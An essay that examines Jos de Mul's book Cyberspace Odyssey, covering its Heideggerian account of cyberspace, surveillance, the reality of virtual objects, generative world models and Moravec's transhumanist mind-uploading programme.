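# Jos de Mul's "Cyberspace Odyssey": Its Arguments About Virtual Worlds and Human Beings

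## The book and its claim that cyberspace has entered everyday life

*Cyberspace Odyssey* (2010), by the Dutch philosopher Jos de Mul, is about how computer networks affect people and the world they live in. In its subtitle, *Towards a Virtual Ontology and Anthropology*, "ontology" refers to the study of what counts as real, and "anthropology" to the philosophical study of what a human being is. De Mul uses "cyberspace" to mean the virtual world opened up by the worldwide computer network, including where it mixes with ordinary life.

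De Mul was professor of philosophical anthropology in Rotterdam from 1994 until he retired in 2022, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's profile, *Jos de Mul*. His book came out in Dutch in 2002, with updated versions in Chinese in 2007 and Turkish in 2008. The 2010 English edition follows the sixth Dutch edition, published the same year. Most chapters began as lectures or articles, some from the 1990s, and De Mul kept revising the book. The English introduction cites his work from 2005, so a sentence in the English edition is not reliable evidence of what he foresaw in 2002.

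According to its publisher's page, *Cyberspace Odyssey* won the Socrates Prize, for the best philosophy book in Dutch, in 2003. That date fits the rule that the jury honours a book from the year before, as described in *Longlist Socratesbeker 2025 bekend!* (Boom, 2024).

The published reception is thin for a prize-winning book. *Review of: Jos de Mul, Cyberspace Odyssee* (Verbeek, 2004) covers the Dutch edition in two pages of a philosophy journal. Nicholas Gane of the University of York reviewed the English edition in two pages in 2011, and booksellers quote his verdict that the philosophical readings in *Cyberspace Odyssey* are "clearly written and engaging". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the psychologist Kenneth Gergen both warmly endorsed the book, but neither was an outsider, since De Mul thanks them in his foreword for their comments.

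The fullest response came from a symposium in Eindhoven in May 2005. Oomen, Osse and Kirkels (2006) collected the papers in *Cyberspace*, together with an interview in which De Mul explained the basic terms to newcomers. In his essay there, he traced how the computer grew from a calculating device into a universal machine that can imitate other machines as well as living and intelligent processes, and ended by asking what people want from cyberspace. Several other contributors defended the human body against the wish to leave it behind. Cor van Halen and Jacob van Kokswijk focused more on daily life, and expected the mobile internet to blur the line between mediated contact and meeting face to face, especially for young people.

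The book has five parts. The first deals with forecasts about technology and with political power. The second turns to the imagination, with chapters on literature from Homer to cyberpunk and on the failure of interactive cinema. The third, "Possible Worlds", covers the informatization of the worldview, digital photography and virtual reality. The fourth is about human beings, covering their identity in the age of the internet, their bodies as cyborgs, and their religion, where De Mul calls for a "digital polytheism". The fifth is mostly about evolution and transhumanism, and returns at the end to the space voyage of the title.

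### The odyssey as a frame

De Mul took the book's plot from a poem and a film. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Greek hero Odysseus needs ten years to get home from the Trojan War because the sea god Poseidon's winds keep blowing his ship off course. De Mul stresses that Odysseus was a reluctant traveller who had feigned madness to avoid military service and, after the war, wanted only to return to his wife Penelope. He sees the same fate in the whole human species. Hominids emerged on the savannas of East Africa, and their descendants spread over the earth. Telescopes and microscopes later let them see beyond the limits of the naked eye, and language had already freed them from the present by letting them recount the past and plan the future. De Mul suggests that *Homo sapiens* may above all be *Homo mobilis*, a being on the move.

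De Mul also uses the *Odyssey* as an early example of a medium changing its content. Travelling singers composed the poem anew at each performance from fixed formulas and stock scenes, and adjusted it to the audience. He compares this stock of material to a database. Writing preserved the poem for later centuries but, in his view, also fundamentally changed its character.

Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) extends the journey through time. It opens with ape-men using tools to extend their territory and closes with an astronaut passing into a posthuman form of life. Technology plays a part in both, and from this De Mul draws his most general claim, that technology is an "ontological machine". In his view, a new technology helps people reach goals they already had, but it also changes what can exist for them and what they can do, and they change along with their world.

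The phrase is more fatalistic than his considered position. If a machine carries humanity along, nobody steers, but De Mul writes in the foreword that the shape of the digital future depends on choices people make now. He does think that some such future "seems inevitable". Odysseus fits this mix of inevitability and choice fairly well, since he cannot choose the wind but can act cleverly wherever he lands. Kubrick's film fits less well, because the astronaut shuts down the ship's computer before the final transformation begins, whereas De Mul holds that the computer, more than the spacecraft, brings that transformation about.

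### How tools open a space

The claim that technology changes what is real depends on a particular sense of "real". De Mul follows the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who treats ontology as the study of how things show up for human beings as real, rather than as an inventory of what exists. Heidegger calls human existence *Dasein*, literally "there-being", to express the idea that people are involved with things from the start, rather than beginning as detached minds. A carpenter, for example, uses a hammer to drive in a nail, in order to mend a roof and keep a family dry. Heidegger calls this web of purposes a world. "Disclosure" is his term for the way a practice or a tool opens up such a world, so that things can appear in it and matter to someone.

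De Mul reaches this position through a short history of ideas about space. Isaac Newton held that space is absolute, a three-dimensional container that would still exist if every body in it vanished. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied that space is only the relations of distance and place among things, so without things there would be no space. Immanuel Kant held that space is a form the human mind gives to experience, rather than something that belongs to things themselves. De Mul compares this to wearing tinted glasses. Someone wearing red ones sees everything as red, and human beings likewise experience everything as spatial. Kant did not think this makes space an illusion, because every outer object we can experience does appear in it.

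Heidegger agreed with Kant that space is tied to human beings but denied that it is merely subjective. He thought people open up spaces through their dealings with real things, which they bring near or leave at a distance. De Mul builds on this and emphasizes equipment. Sailors opened geographical space with ships, and physicists opened atomic space with electron microscopes. Laws and buildings create social space, and rites create sacred space. Once open, a space shapes what people do next. Merchants who found a trade route and built stopping places along it established a corridor for those who came later. De Mul therefore treats a space as a repertoire of possible actions, as in the phrase "room for negotiation".

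Spaces can overlap, and a dominant one can reorganise another from within. For the ancient Greeks, the story of Odysseus was a rough map of the known world, a link to the gods and their temples, and a code of behaviour. De Mul treats cyberspace as another space that people have opened with equipment, and he expects it to mix with the older ones as they mixed with each other.

A physicist could object that the distance between two planets existed before the telescope. De Mul can accept this, because he is writing about the space in which people can act, and he leaves open the dispute between followers of Newton and Leibniz over the nature of space. But if a legal system and the room in a household budget are also spaces, calling cyberspace a space tells us rather little. His argument therefore depends on showing which actions cyberspace makes possible and which it reshapes.

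### Emigration and colonization

De Mul argues that people "emigrate" to cyberspace when they move part of their affairs into virtual environments, while cyberspace "colonizes" everyday life, often without anyone noticing. His plainest example is a shopper who pays for groceries with a bank card. The transaction takes place both in an actual supermarket and in what he calls the "postgeographical" area of cyberspace.

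De Mul does not develop the supermarket example further, but it meets the test set by his theory of space, because the network changes what a shopper can do and what follows from doing it. When the shopper pays, the terminal sends a request over a network, the bank's computers check the account, and an approval comes back within seconds. The purchase depends on the network even though nobody at the till has sat down at a screen to go online. If the connection fails, a shopper without cash goes home without groceries. The payment also leaves a record that a coin would not have left.

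De Mul's example for time is a duet that the singer Erykah Badu recorded in 1999 with Bob Marley, who had died in 1981. Engineers cut and pasted Marley's voice into the new recording. The listener hears a duet between two people who never recorded together, an experience De Mul calls "post-historic".

De Mul thinks the "electronic superhighway", the favourite metaphor of the 1990s, describes cyberspace poorly. Those who used it compared computers to cars, cables to roads, and information to passengers and freight. The comparison works for the transport of information but misleads about distance, because a website on another continent usually takes no noticeably longer to reach than one on a computer next door. He therefore thinks that people who picture the internet as a road will misjudge its social and political effects.

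De Mul is right that borders no longer affect how fast a message travels, but "postgeographical" is too strong a word because borders still determine whose law applies to it. De Mul (2015) himself gives evidence against the term in *Gemedieerd vertrouwen in de overheid* ("Mediated Trust in Government"), an essay on Dutch digital services. He observes that much of the internet is foreign and privately owned, so a national government often cannot guarantee its safety. He adds that the "backrooms" where someone analyses a citizen's data may lie far outside the country.

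Many writers of the 1990s had expected cyberspace to be more separate from everyday life. The Institute for the Future's blog *Future Now* describes a set of "myths of cyberspace", spread by figures such as Al Gore and Nicholas Negroponte, that accompanied predictions of the end of history, politics and space. One version promised escape from the body. Meredith Underwood, quoted by the interviewer in *A Conversation with John Frow*, described the picture of the internet as a "disembodied utopia" free of the markers of gender, race, age and infirmity.

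In his 2010 foreword, De Mul says that events refuted the idea of cyberspace as an autonomous free zone. The counterculture lost out to Silicon Valley and its advertisers, and users brought their offline traits and prejudices with them. The technology journalist John Naughton reaches much the same conclusion in *Book Review*, a post on his blog Memex about Astra Taylor's *The People's Platform*. He dates the change to 1993, when the Mosaic browser brought companies online, and says that the online and offline worlds then merged. Naughton believes that the early network was a separate place, without crime or surveillance. This is compatible with De Mul's foreword, which describes hopes that failed as the network grew.

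De Mul's boldest claim is that nobody can opt out of cyberspace. He wrote in 2010 that switching off the computer no longer helps, and that even people who stay offline feel the effects. Much of the world's population was still offline then, but most people now use the internet. Dutch public services are a harder test of the claim, because citizens can't go to a competitor. De Mul reports that the interior minister announced in 2013 that citizens should be able to do all their business with the state online by 2017. By 2015, the agency for the unemployed had limited personal contact with a job coach to a tenth of job seekers and sent the rest to a website, even if they disliked computers. Users in a trade-union survey graded the website 2.7 out of 10.

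Nearly a fifth of respondents to a survey by the national ombudsman said that government systems had at some point held wrong data about them. More than 48,000 people responded, but the ombudsman ran the survey with a consumer television programme, which may well have attracted people with a grievance. The result is therefore not a reliable estimate of how common such errors were in the country.

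De Mul also uses the concept of cyberspace loosely. He defines it by the worldwide *network*, but counts the chips in cars, toys and pacemakers as part of the colonization. A pacemaker that exchanges no data with other devices is no more a part of cyberspace than a pocket calculator is. The thesis is strongest where devices are connected, and connection also makes them hard to see. In *The Network of Waves*, Kluitenberg (2006) argued that in public space, which he called "hybrid", the less people notice the equipment around them, the harder it becomes to take a critical attitude to it.

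### Big Brother and the limits of control

If networks run through shops and welfare offices, whoever controls the networks has power over ordinary life. Two chapters in the first part of the book are about this power. Chapter 2 is about how information technology transforms political space. Chapter 3, "Big Brother Does Not Live Here Anymore: Power and Impotence in Cyberspace", refers in its title to the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Its sections include "Living in a Beta State", "Big Brother in the Labyrinth" and "Limits to Controllability".

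The book's title fits a view common in the Netherlands in the web's early years. Drees (1995), in *Wijsgerige aspecten van informatica* ("Philosophical Aspects of Informatics"), wrote that the internet had turned out to be an anarchic patchwork rather than a Big Brother. He also cautioned that commerce might bring more structure and that it would then matter who selects the information people see, a caution that has held up better than his description of the internet.

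De Mul returned to this subject in his 2015 essay on trust, a separate work that he wrote long after the chapter and that reflects his later thinking. In it he proposes a "law of uncontrollable complexification". According to this law, officials bring in computers because society has become too complex to run on paper. The computers let them collect and combine far more data, but the possible combinations multiply faster than anyone can survey, so officials need still more computing to cope. As examples, he cites a Dutch tax office system that cost over 200 million euros, never worked and was abandoned in 2014, and another government project that failed a year later after costing nearly 900 million. De Mul notes that the national audit office blamed ambitions out of proportion to staff, money and time. The two failures are consistent with either his law or this more ordinary explanation.

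Ordinary users also have trouble keeping up. De Mul writes that information technology is in a permanent "beta state", the programmer's term for software released before it is finished. Devices and websites change before people have become familiar with them, so people have little basis for trusting them.

If the title of chapter 3 means that the watcher has left, events in 2013 contradicted it. That year Edward Snowden, who had worked as a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents that revealed mass collection of telephone and internet data. De Mul wrote in 2015 that after WikiLeaks and Snowden the problem was no longer only official carelessness, and that some governments had deliberately damaged the values of the rule of law.

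De Mul's account of what had changed starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Under absolute monarchy the ruler displayed his power and hid the prisoner. The modern state reversed this, on the model of the panopticon, a round prison in which one guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The prisoners cannot tell whether the guard is at his post, so they discipline themselves. A security camera works on shoplifters in the same way, though they can at least see the camera and estimate the risk. Someone who uses a search engine or a social network sees only a simple page, while the owner stores and combines data for purposes the user may not be able to imagine. De Mul calls this "invisible visibility". He concludes that people have moved from a society of risk, where they can estimate the odds, to a society of uncertainty, where they cannot.

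De Mul does not draw out an awkward implication of his argument, that invisible visibility should have less power over conduct than the panopticon had. Foucault's prisoners behave because they know that somebody may be looking, and people who do not suspect a watcher have no reason to discipline themselves. The power of invisible visibility must therefore come from something else. De Mul's own examples suggest that it comes from arranging people's options, which works even if nobody feels watched. Amazon compared each customer's purchases with those of others to choose what to show next, a method that by his account already brought in more than a third of its revenue. Facebook's algorithms decided which of their friends' messages users saw.

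A state can have the power to record a great deal about its citizens and still be unable to build a working tax system, because gathering data is easier than governing with them. But the evidence does not support the hope that complexity protects anyone. *Ons mobieltje gaat verder dan het alziend oog van Orwell* ("Our Mobile Goes Further Than Orwell's All-Seeing Eye"), published in the Dutch opinion weekly Wynia's Week, lists what a smartphone logs, from searches and apps to the owner's movements, and says that Google's and Apple's operating systems can pass on more or less all of it. The piece is polemical and relies on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the ability to pass data on does not prove that a company always does so. Even so, a phone that tracks its owner's location records much more than the card payment in the supermarket does.

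People who accept this diagnosis disagree about who should answer for it. In *Het internet is stuk* ("The Internet Is Broken"), Stikker (2025) blames naivety and short-sightedness. She holds everyone responsible, each in their own way, in part because shared responsibility makes a shared change of course possible. De Mul notes in his essay that hardly anyone has the time or the legal and technical knowledge to get through dozens of pages of terms, which is a reason to put less of the burden on users. He asks the government to issue "digital product information" with its services, like the leaflet in a box of medicine, stating which data it uses and what it links them to. He concedes that citizens could never be fully certain this information was complete.

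## Whether virtual worlds are real

The third part of *Cyberspace Odyssey* turns from power to what counts as real. De Mul holds that virtual worlds have a reality of their own. He sees them as an example of a wider change, the informatization of the worldview, in which information technology reshapes people's picture of reality as mechanics did in early modern Europe. Chapter 7 covers the wider change, and chapter 9, "Digital Dasein", covers virtual reality. De Mul developed both from articles he published in 1999.

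### From mechanics to information

In the article on which chapter 7 is based, De Mul takes his model from the Dutch historian of science E. J. Dijksterhuis, whose *The Mechanization of the World Picture* (1950) describes the rise of mechanics in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. De Mul finds the same pattern in the computer age. New technology changes the sciences, then affects the whole culture, and eventually changes how people picture the world.

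De Mul sums up the mechanistic worldview in three postulates: analysability, lawfulness and controllability. Someone who takes a clock apart finds wheels and springs, learns the laws that govern their motion, and can then make the clock run faster or slower. The corresponding postulates of the "informationistic" worldview are synthesizability, programmability and manipulability. A programmer builds a clock on a screen from pieces of code, decides which rules its hands follow, and can make them run backwards. De Mul grants that the new worldview keeps some features of the old one, such as its reliance on mathematics.

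He also thinks that much confusion about "information" comes from mixing up its three dimensions. The syntactic dimension concerns the signs and their arrangement, the semantic dimension their meaning, and the pragmatic dimension their effect on whoever receives them. If a hospital sends a doctor one of eight equally likely code words, the message carries three bits (log₂ 8 = 3) under the mathematical theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, whether the word stands for a fire or for lunch. If the doctor starts running, she does so because of the word's meaning and her situation, not because of the number of bits.

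This distinction limits what De Mul himself can claim when he writes that genetic engineers treat living organisms as programmable. A DNA sequence is information in the syntactic sense. Its effect depends on the cell containing it and the cell's surroundings, so an engineer can rewrite the sequence without knowing what organism will result.

### Sciences of the possible

De Mul expects informatization to produce "modal sciences", which study what could exist and how to make it. The word "modal" comes from logic, where it describes statements about possibility and necessity. De Mul found the idea in the work of the Danish theoretical biologist Claus Emmeche, whom he quotes in *Virtual Reality* (1999), the article on which chapter 9 is based. Emmeche was writing about artificial life, a field in which researchers write programs that behave in some ways like living things.

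In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray filled a simulated computer with small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. His first program was 80 instructions long. Shorter programs soon evolved that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' code. Ray had not designed these parasites. He could then change the rules and run evolution again. In *Is life as a multiverse phenomenon?*, Emmeche accepts artificial life as a fact, at least as a branch of research, much as Kant accepted Newton's physics and asked what made such a science possible. Accepting the branch of research leaves open whether any of the programs are alive.

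De Mul and four Rotterdam colleagues took the idea further in *Calculemus@human* (Drosterij, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2000), a report for the Dutch government's advisory council on science policy. *Calculemus@human* describes a shift from *mimesis* (Greek for imitation) to *poiesis* (making). Modern science tried to depict reality as accurately as possible, whereas simulations let researchers repeat and vary events that happened only once, such as the evolution of life on earth. The report suggests that the humanities might make the same shift, and points to games such as *SimCity*, in which players change variables and watch a city develop.

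The break with older science is less sharp than this makes it sound. Astronomers could already use Newton's mechanics to calculate how a planet would move around a heavier sun, and nineteenth-century chemists made compounds that had never existed before. Computers have greatly increased the number of possibilities a researcher can examine, but this is a difference of degree.

In later work, De Mul made the database his main image for this way of thinking. *Digital Recombination*, Ruben's student notes on one of De Mul's essays, lists a database's four basic operations as add, browse, change and delete. In *Post History*, De Mul (2006) applied the image to biology. He wrote that genetic engineers now see the gene pool as a database of infinitely many virtual life forms that people can actualize "at will", rather than as the accidental result of evolution.

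Protein design is a good test of that phrase. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. In 2003 the group of David Baker, who won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins with computers, made Top7, a chain of 93 amino acids with a shape unknown in nature. The researchers specified the shape and had a computer search for a sequence that would fold into it. Designers now also use AI models trained on the structures of known proteins, for example to propose proteins that bind to a chosen target.

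This is modal science in De Mul's sense, because the researchers were looking for molecules that did not yet exist. A sequence picked at random from 10¹³⁰ possibilities would almost never fold into a chosen shape, so their success is remarkable. But designers still have to make and test their candidates in the laboratory, and many fail, so nobody is actualizing proteins at will. The successes also rely on regularities in how chains fold and stick to each other, so the programmable world of chapter 7 still depends on the lawful world of mechanics.

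De Mul came close to this point himself in *Redesigning Design*, an essay from about 2011. It compares the space of possible designs to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library in which nearly all the books are worthless. Most recombinations likewise have little or no value, so someone has to narrow the choice. De Mul gives this job to a "metadesigner", who sets up a space in which unskilled users can make good things. His *Possible Printings* (2016) extends the proposal to 3D printing.

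The word "informationistic" has had limited use outside De Mul's work. The Polish logician Witold Marciszewski adopted it on the blog Calculemus. *The Informationistic Worldview Emerging from the 21st Century Science*, published there, divides European thought into three periods with the key concepts God, hardware and software, but its central question is how insight and algorithm help each other in solving problems. Marciszewski was thus more interested in how people know things than in what exists. He borrowed De Mul's term and historical scheme, but not the Heideggerian philosophy on which De Mul based his account of virtual worlds.

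### What makes a world virtual

De Mul introduces virtual reality as the latest step in a series of computer interfaces. To remove a file, users first typed the command "delete". Later they dragged a picture of the file to a picture of a wastepaper basket. In virtual reality they would pick the file up and throw it into a basket beside their chair.

De Mul distinguishes three elements of virtual reality. Immersion means users experience the environment from the inside, usually through a headset with a separate image for each eye. Painted panoramas and theme-park rides also offer this to some degree. Navigation means users can move around, because sensors track the head and body and the computer adjusts the view. Interaction means users can handle objects, which respond, and can meet other users through avatars, the figures that represent them. In the arcade game *Dactyl Nightmare*, players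 shot at each other's avatars while a virtual pterodactyl tried to carry them off.

De Mul also applies a distinction that the writer Michael Joyce drew for hypertext. Users of an "exploratory" world can do only what its makers have provided for, while users of a "constructive" world help to program it. *Dactyl Nightmare* was exploratory. De Mul's example of a constructive world is *AlphaWorld*, an early online world whose inhabitants built on their own virtual land. He admits that *AlphaWorld*, which people viewed on an ordinary screen, lacked full immersion. His most important example therefore has only two of his three elements, which suggests that his argument about reality depends much more on what users can change than on immersion.

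The word "virtual" has two meanings. Medieval scholars coined the Latin *virtualis* to translate Aristotle's *dynamis*, which means potentiality or power. Around 1700 the term entered optics, where a virtual image is what someone sees in a mirror, an object that appears to be behind the glass although nothing is there. A century later it entered mechanics, in a sense much closer to Aristotle's. An engineer who wants to know whether a seesaw will balance can imagine a tiny tilt, δθ, which the seesaw could make but never does. A child of weight W₁ at distance a from the pivot would sink by a·δθ, and a child of weight W₂ at distance b would rise by b·δθ. The seesaw balances if the work done on the two sides cancels out, so that W₁a = W₂b.

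De Mul thinks most writers on virtual reality use "virtual" in the sense that applies to a mirror image, and therefore ask whether virtual objects are really there. He prefers a second sense, in which a virtual thing has the potential to become actual.

### The virtual teacup

The American philosopher Michael Heim, in *The Metaphysics of Virtual Reality* (1993), defined the virtual as "real in effect but not in fact". This definition accounts for users' experiences without adding virtual objects to the things that exist. A pilot in a flight simulator, for example, has nearly the same sensations as in the air, but there is no aircraft that could crash. Likewise, a user who sees a virtual teacup roll off a table may reach out to catch it, although no physical cup is falling.

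De Mul accepts that virtual things have real effects and argues that loving or hating someone in a virtual world is as real as doing so elsewhere. He is right about love and hate, because the people are real. A virtual cup is a harder case because it can startle someone but cannot hold tea, and this is the difference Heim's phrase "not in fact" describes. De Mul's position was also less settled than his article suggests, since the report by Drosterij and colleagues cites Heim's definition and calls virtual worlds appearance that is real in its effects.

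The French theorist Jean Baudrillard worried that media become a way for reality to disappear. In an interview that Drosterij and colleagues quote, he describes three stages in the history of media. At first, media duplicate an existing reality. Then people begin to make things with their reproduction in mind, as when politicians adapt to the camera. In the last stage, which Baudrillard called "hyperreal", there is nothing left to reproduce. Digital images give his view some support, because what looks like a photograph may be a recording, a collage or an invention. A designer might draw a teacup that doesn't exist, and a factory might later make a china cup to match the picture.

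De Mul agrees that the virtual cup needs no original but denies that this makes it unreal. He suspects Baudrillard of nostalgia for the old opposition between reality and illusion. His reply succeeds on its own terms, since the first clay cup had no original either. But it does not help someone who sees a picture of a flooded town and needs to know whether to send boats, because that person still has to tell reality from illusion.

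The most direct challenge comes from William Armstrong, who also drew on Heidegger. In a 1994 article he conceded that the computer opens a kind of space but held that it contains no things, "merely images, thoughts of and references to locations left behind". Heidegger's late essays strengthen this view. A virtual jug cannot quench anyone's thirst, and in one of these essays Heidegger writes that a jug is what it is because it holds wine and someone can pour from it for guests or for the gods.

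De Mul answers with Heidegger's earlier account of tools. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had called virtual reality "postsymbolic" communication, and the artist Simon Penny had objected that a virtual teacup is still a representation of a teacup. De Mul thinks Penny was correct but missed Lanier's point. To someone acting inside the virtual world, the cup is first of all a thing to pick up, move or throw. Heidegger calls such a thing *zuhanden*, or "available", and De Mul believes Armstrong overlooked this quality.

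De Mul supports this with Heidegger's example of a Greek temple. The temple portrays nothing, but it brings together a people's births, deaths, victories and defeats in a shared world. A made thing can therefore open up a world without depicting one. If a player throws the virtual cup at a switch and a door opens, she is using the cup, and it would be odd to say she is only looking at a picture of one.

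But a chess king passes the same test. Players move it, protect it and care what happens to it, and nobody concludes that there is a monarch on the board. De Mul has shown that virtual things can have a place in people's practical lives. When he calls this "another mode of reality", he means "reality" in Heidegger's sense, the way things show up as mattering to human beings. Armstrong may therefore be wrong that virtual worlds contain nothing to use. Heim, however, can still deny that the virtual cup is a cup, even if he accepts everything De Mul says about using it.

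### Chalmers and the fictionalists

De Mul's article leaves open what sort of thing a virtual cup is. The philosopher David Chalmers addresses that question in *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and his later book *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual objects are digital objects, which are data structures in a computer. These data structures exist and have causal powers, since they can affect one another and change what appears on the screen. On this view, a virtual cup is a real digital object but not a real cup. Some virtual things are also real examples of their kind, such as a virtual calculator, which does calculate, and a conversation between avatars.

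Fictionalists think the cup exists only in a story. In *Half-Real* (2005), the game scholar Jesper Juul argued that video games combine real rules with fictional worlds, so a player who slays a dragon has really won but has not really killed anything. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman replied to Chalmers in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019), using Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears use real stumps as props, but there are no bears. In the same way, the computer's images and processes are real props for a fictional teacup.

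Chalmers better explains objects that serve the same function inside a computer as outside it, such as money or a written contract, but the fictionalists better explain a virtual cup. An online world may keep one record of the cup on a central server and a copy on every player's machine, while the players see a single cup. It is easier to say that they share a fiction than to decide which data structure is the cup.

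De Mul wrote long before this exchange, and his position doesn't settle it. Both sides mostly discuss objects that are already there, whereas De Mul asks what happens when people can rewrite the objects around them. The inhabitants of *AlphaWorld* had to live with what their neighbours built, which makes the virtual world more like a town than a novel, even if a fictionalist could answer that novelists rewrite their characters too.

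### Programmable things and thrown users

For Heidegger, a human being is a "thrown project". People are projects because they are always reaching towards future possibilities, and thrown because they start from a situation they did not choose. De Mul argues that virtual reality makes things projects too. Earlier philosophers often treated human beings as objects with fixed properties, but people now treat objects as open possibilities, like human beings, and can program them to suit a purpose.

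Taken literally, this goes too far. A virtual door that opens on Tuesdays has no future it cares about, and the project belongs to whoever programmed the door. De Mul allows in a footnote that artificial intelligence and artificial life may one day produce non-human beings with their own projects, which implies that ordinary virtual objects have none.

De Mul also considers virtual reality, in a sense, the final triumph of the modern will to control. But its users are not gods. They keep a mortal body outside the virtual world, and inside it they meet other people whose plans often oppose theirs. Programmed worlds also develop their own kinds of chance and fate. De Mul thinks that the more deeply people intervene in a world, the more deeply they face chance. Ray's parasites support this view, since they appeared in a world whose every rule Ray had chosen. De Mul says that human beings remain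 "thrown projects", but the emphasis moves from "thrown" to "project".

The philosopher and game designer Stefano Gualeni has turned some of these ideas into games. De Mul wrote the foreword to Gualeni (2015), *Virtual Worlds as Philosophical Tools*, which argues that designers can build a thought experiment as a virtual world and let people act in it. In the game *Necessary Evil*, the player controls a minor monster that can neither leave its room nor do anything useful there. The computer-controlled hero attacks it on sight. The game is an exploratory world in which the player has almost no project, so it shows how much the freedom De Mul describes depends on the designer.

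Since 1999 the equipment has improved much as De Mul expected. He described expensive stand-alone systems, while Meta's Quest 3S, a headset with its own processor and motion tracking, went on sale in 2024 for about $300. But demand has been disappointing. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost more than $19 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 the company cut jobs there and closed several game studios. Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, had more than 100 million daily users in 2025, most of them on ordinary screens. Constructive worlds have therefore flourished without immersion, which De Mul listed as the first element of virtual reality.

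### Worlds that nobody has stored

De Mul wrote in 1999 that users can explore only places that someone has programmed in advance and stored in the computer's memory. This claim was too strong even then, because the game *Rogue* (1980) assembled a new dungeon for each player. Its makers had written the rules for building the rooms but had never seen most of them.

Newer systems do not use such rules. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, starts from a written description and generates a landscape at 24 frames a second as the user moves through it, so nobody draws the landscape in advance. In January 2026 Google opened a version called Project Genie to some paying subscribers. Users can also change the world without programming it, for example by typing in a change of weather. This blurs De Mul's distinction between exploratory and constructive worlds. His claim holds only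 in a weaker form, that the system's training limits what can appear.

The teacup example works differently in these worlds. In an ordinary game, a player who leaves a cup on a table can expect to find it there later because the program has stored its position. Chalmers can identify the virtual cup with that record. Genie 3, as announced, built no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene and kept its earlier images in memory for about a minute. If the cup is on the table when the user returns, the system has generated it again from those images, and after a longer absence the cup may be gone.

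Armstrong's complaint that cyberspace contains only images applies better to this cup than to the virtual worlds of the 1990s. De Mul could still reply that the user can pick the cup up. But a thing is available, in Heidegger's sense, partly because it stays where people leave it. A carpenter could not work with a hammer that might vanish whenever he looked away. A system with a longer memory would answer this objection.

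## Transhumanism and the prospect of successors to humanity

People who use the virtual worlds De Mul describes still have mortal bodies outside them. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, regard the mortal body as an engineering problem. De Mul discusses them in chapter 14, which he developed from an article published first online and then, in 2001, in print.

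### A quarrel among humanists

The article opens with a dispute inside humanism, the tradition that trusts in human reason and in people's ability to develop themselves. Harry Kunneman, then rector of the University for Humanist Studies in Utrecht, had observed that humanists once attacked religious dogma in the name of equality and self-realization, and believed that history was moving toward their ideals. By the end of the twentieth century they had to defend themselves against postmodern thinkers, who distrusted the belief that science can bring the world under control. Many humanists dismissed these critics as nihilists. Kunneman thought this was a mistake, because the critics appealed to humanist values such as self-criticism.

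Kunneman then divided both humanism and postmodernism into good and bad forms. He preferred the humanism of the sixteenth-century essayist Montaigne, with its attention to the body and to particular circumstances, to the later humanism allied with technological control. He also preferred the postmodernism of the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to that of a consumer culture in which the video clip replaces the novel and the data bank replaces the filing card.

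In *Transhumanism*, de Mul objects that Kunneman criticizes thinking in ranked opposites, such as high and low, but relies on them in his own case. Kunneman also rejects "bad" postmodernism with hardly any argument, although he had blamed other humanists for doing the same. De Mul insists only that humanists must answer technological culture, because its most radical supporters claim to be the true humanists. He does not want to reverse the ranking and defend that culture against Kunneman.

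The Dutch transhumanist association, founded in 1997, described transhumanism as humanism with something added. De Mul (2001) writes in *Transhumanismo*, the Spanish version of the article, that transhumanists share most beliefs of ordinary humanists. They think people are part of nature, free, equal and responsible for one another, and that no god planned the world. But they also refuse to accept a lifespan of about eighty years as natural or good. Humanists have mostly relied on education to improve people, whereas transhumanists would also use genetic engineering, implants and, for those who die too soon, deep freezing.

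Transhumanism and humanism have common roots. Nick Bostrom's *A history of transhumanist thought* traces transhumanism to the "rational humanism" that grew out of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. De Mul names the novelist Aldous Huxley among the early sources, but it was his brother Julian, a biologist, who made the word "transhumanism" known in 1957. Julian Huxley later became the first president of the British Humanist Association.

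The common roots of humanism and transhumanism do not settle who has understood self-realization correctly. A woman who learns the piano at sixty develops an ability she has as a human being, but if she replaces her brain with a faster one, she may only have made something else that plays the piano. Kunneman could have drawn an argument against the transhumanists from Montaigne, his favourite humanist, who wrote about his kidney stones and ageing as part of a life worth living. The strength of that argument depends on whether someone remains the same person after going into a machine.

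### Moravec's programme

De Mul considers *Mind Children* (1988), by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, one of the most radical versions of the transhumanist programme. Moravec begins with the body's weaknesses. Accidents, poisons, radiation and bad diets damage it easily. People run slowly, tire quickly and need writing and computers to make up for their poor memories. In some parts of the world the average lifespan has risen from about 20 years to 80, but the maximum has stayed at around 120. Moravec expects artificial organs and genetic engineering to help but not to remove the limits of biological material.

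His solution is to move the mind to a machine, which is now usually called mind uploading. A robot surgeon opens the skull and presses a hand with billions of microscopic sensors against the brain. A computer uses the electrical and chemical signals to build a simulation of the top layer of tissue. The patient is awake and can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. If she notices no difference, the surgeon leaves the simulation connected, removes the layer and goes on to the next. At the end the skull is empty, and the program runs in a robot's mechanical brain.

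Like software, a mind in this form can be backed up, so losing a robot body no longer means death. People who never died would soon fill the earth, but they could move to other planets, where machine bodies would be better suited than flesh. A mind could travel over a network and load itself into a body there.

Moravec treats this as only a first step, because the new mind would still have many limits of the old one. It could have eyes that zoom or see infrared light, speed up its memory and install a language as a module. Many minds would probably give up physical bodies and live in virtual worlds. They could merge, wholly or in part, and take in the skills and experiences of other species. In his scenario, a single civilization eventually spreads outwards from the sun, turning lifeless matter into mind and negotiating a merger with any other civilizations it meets.

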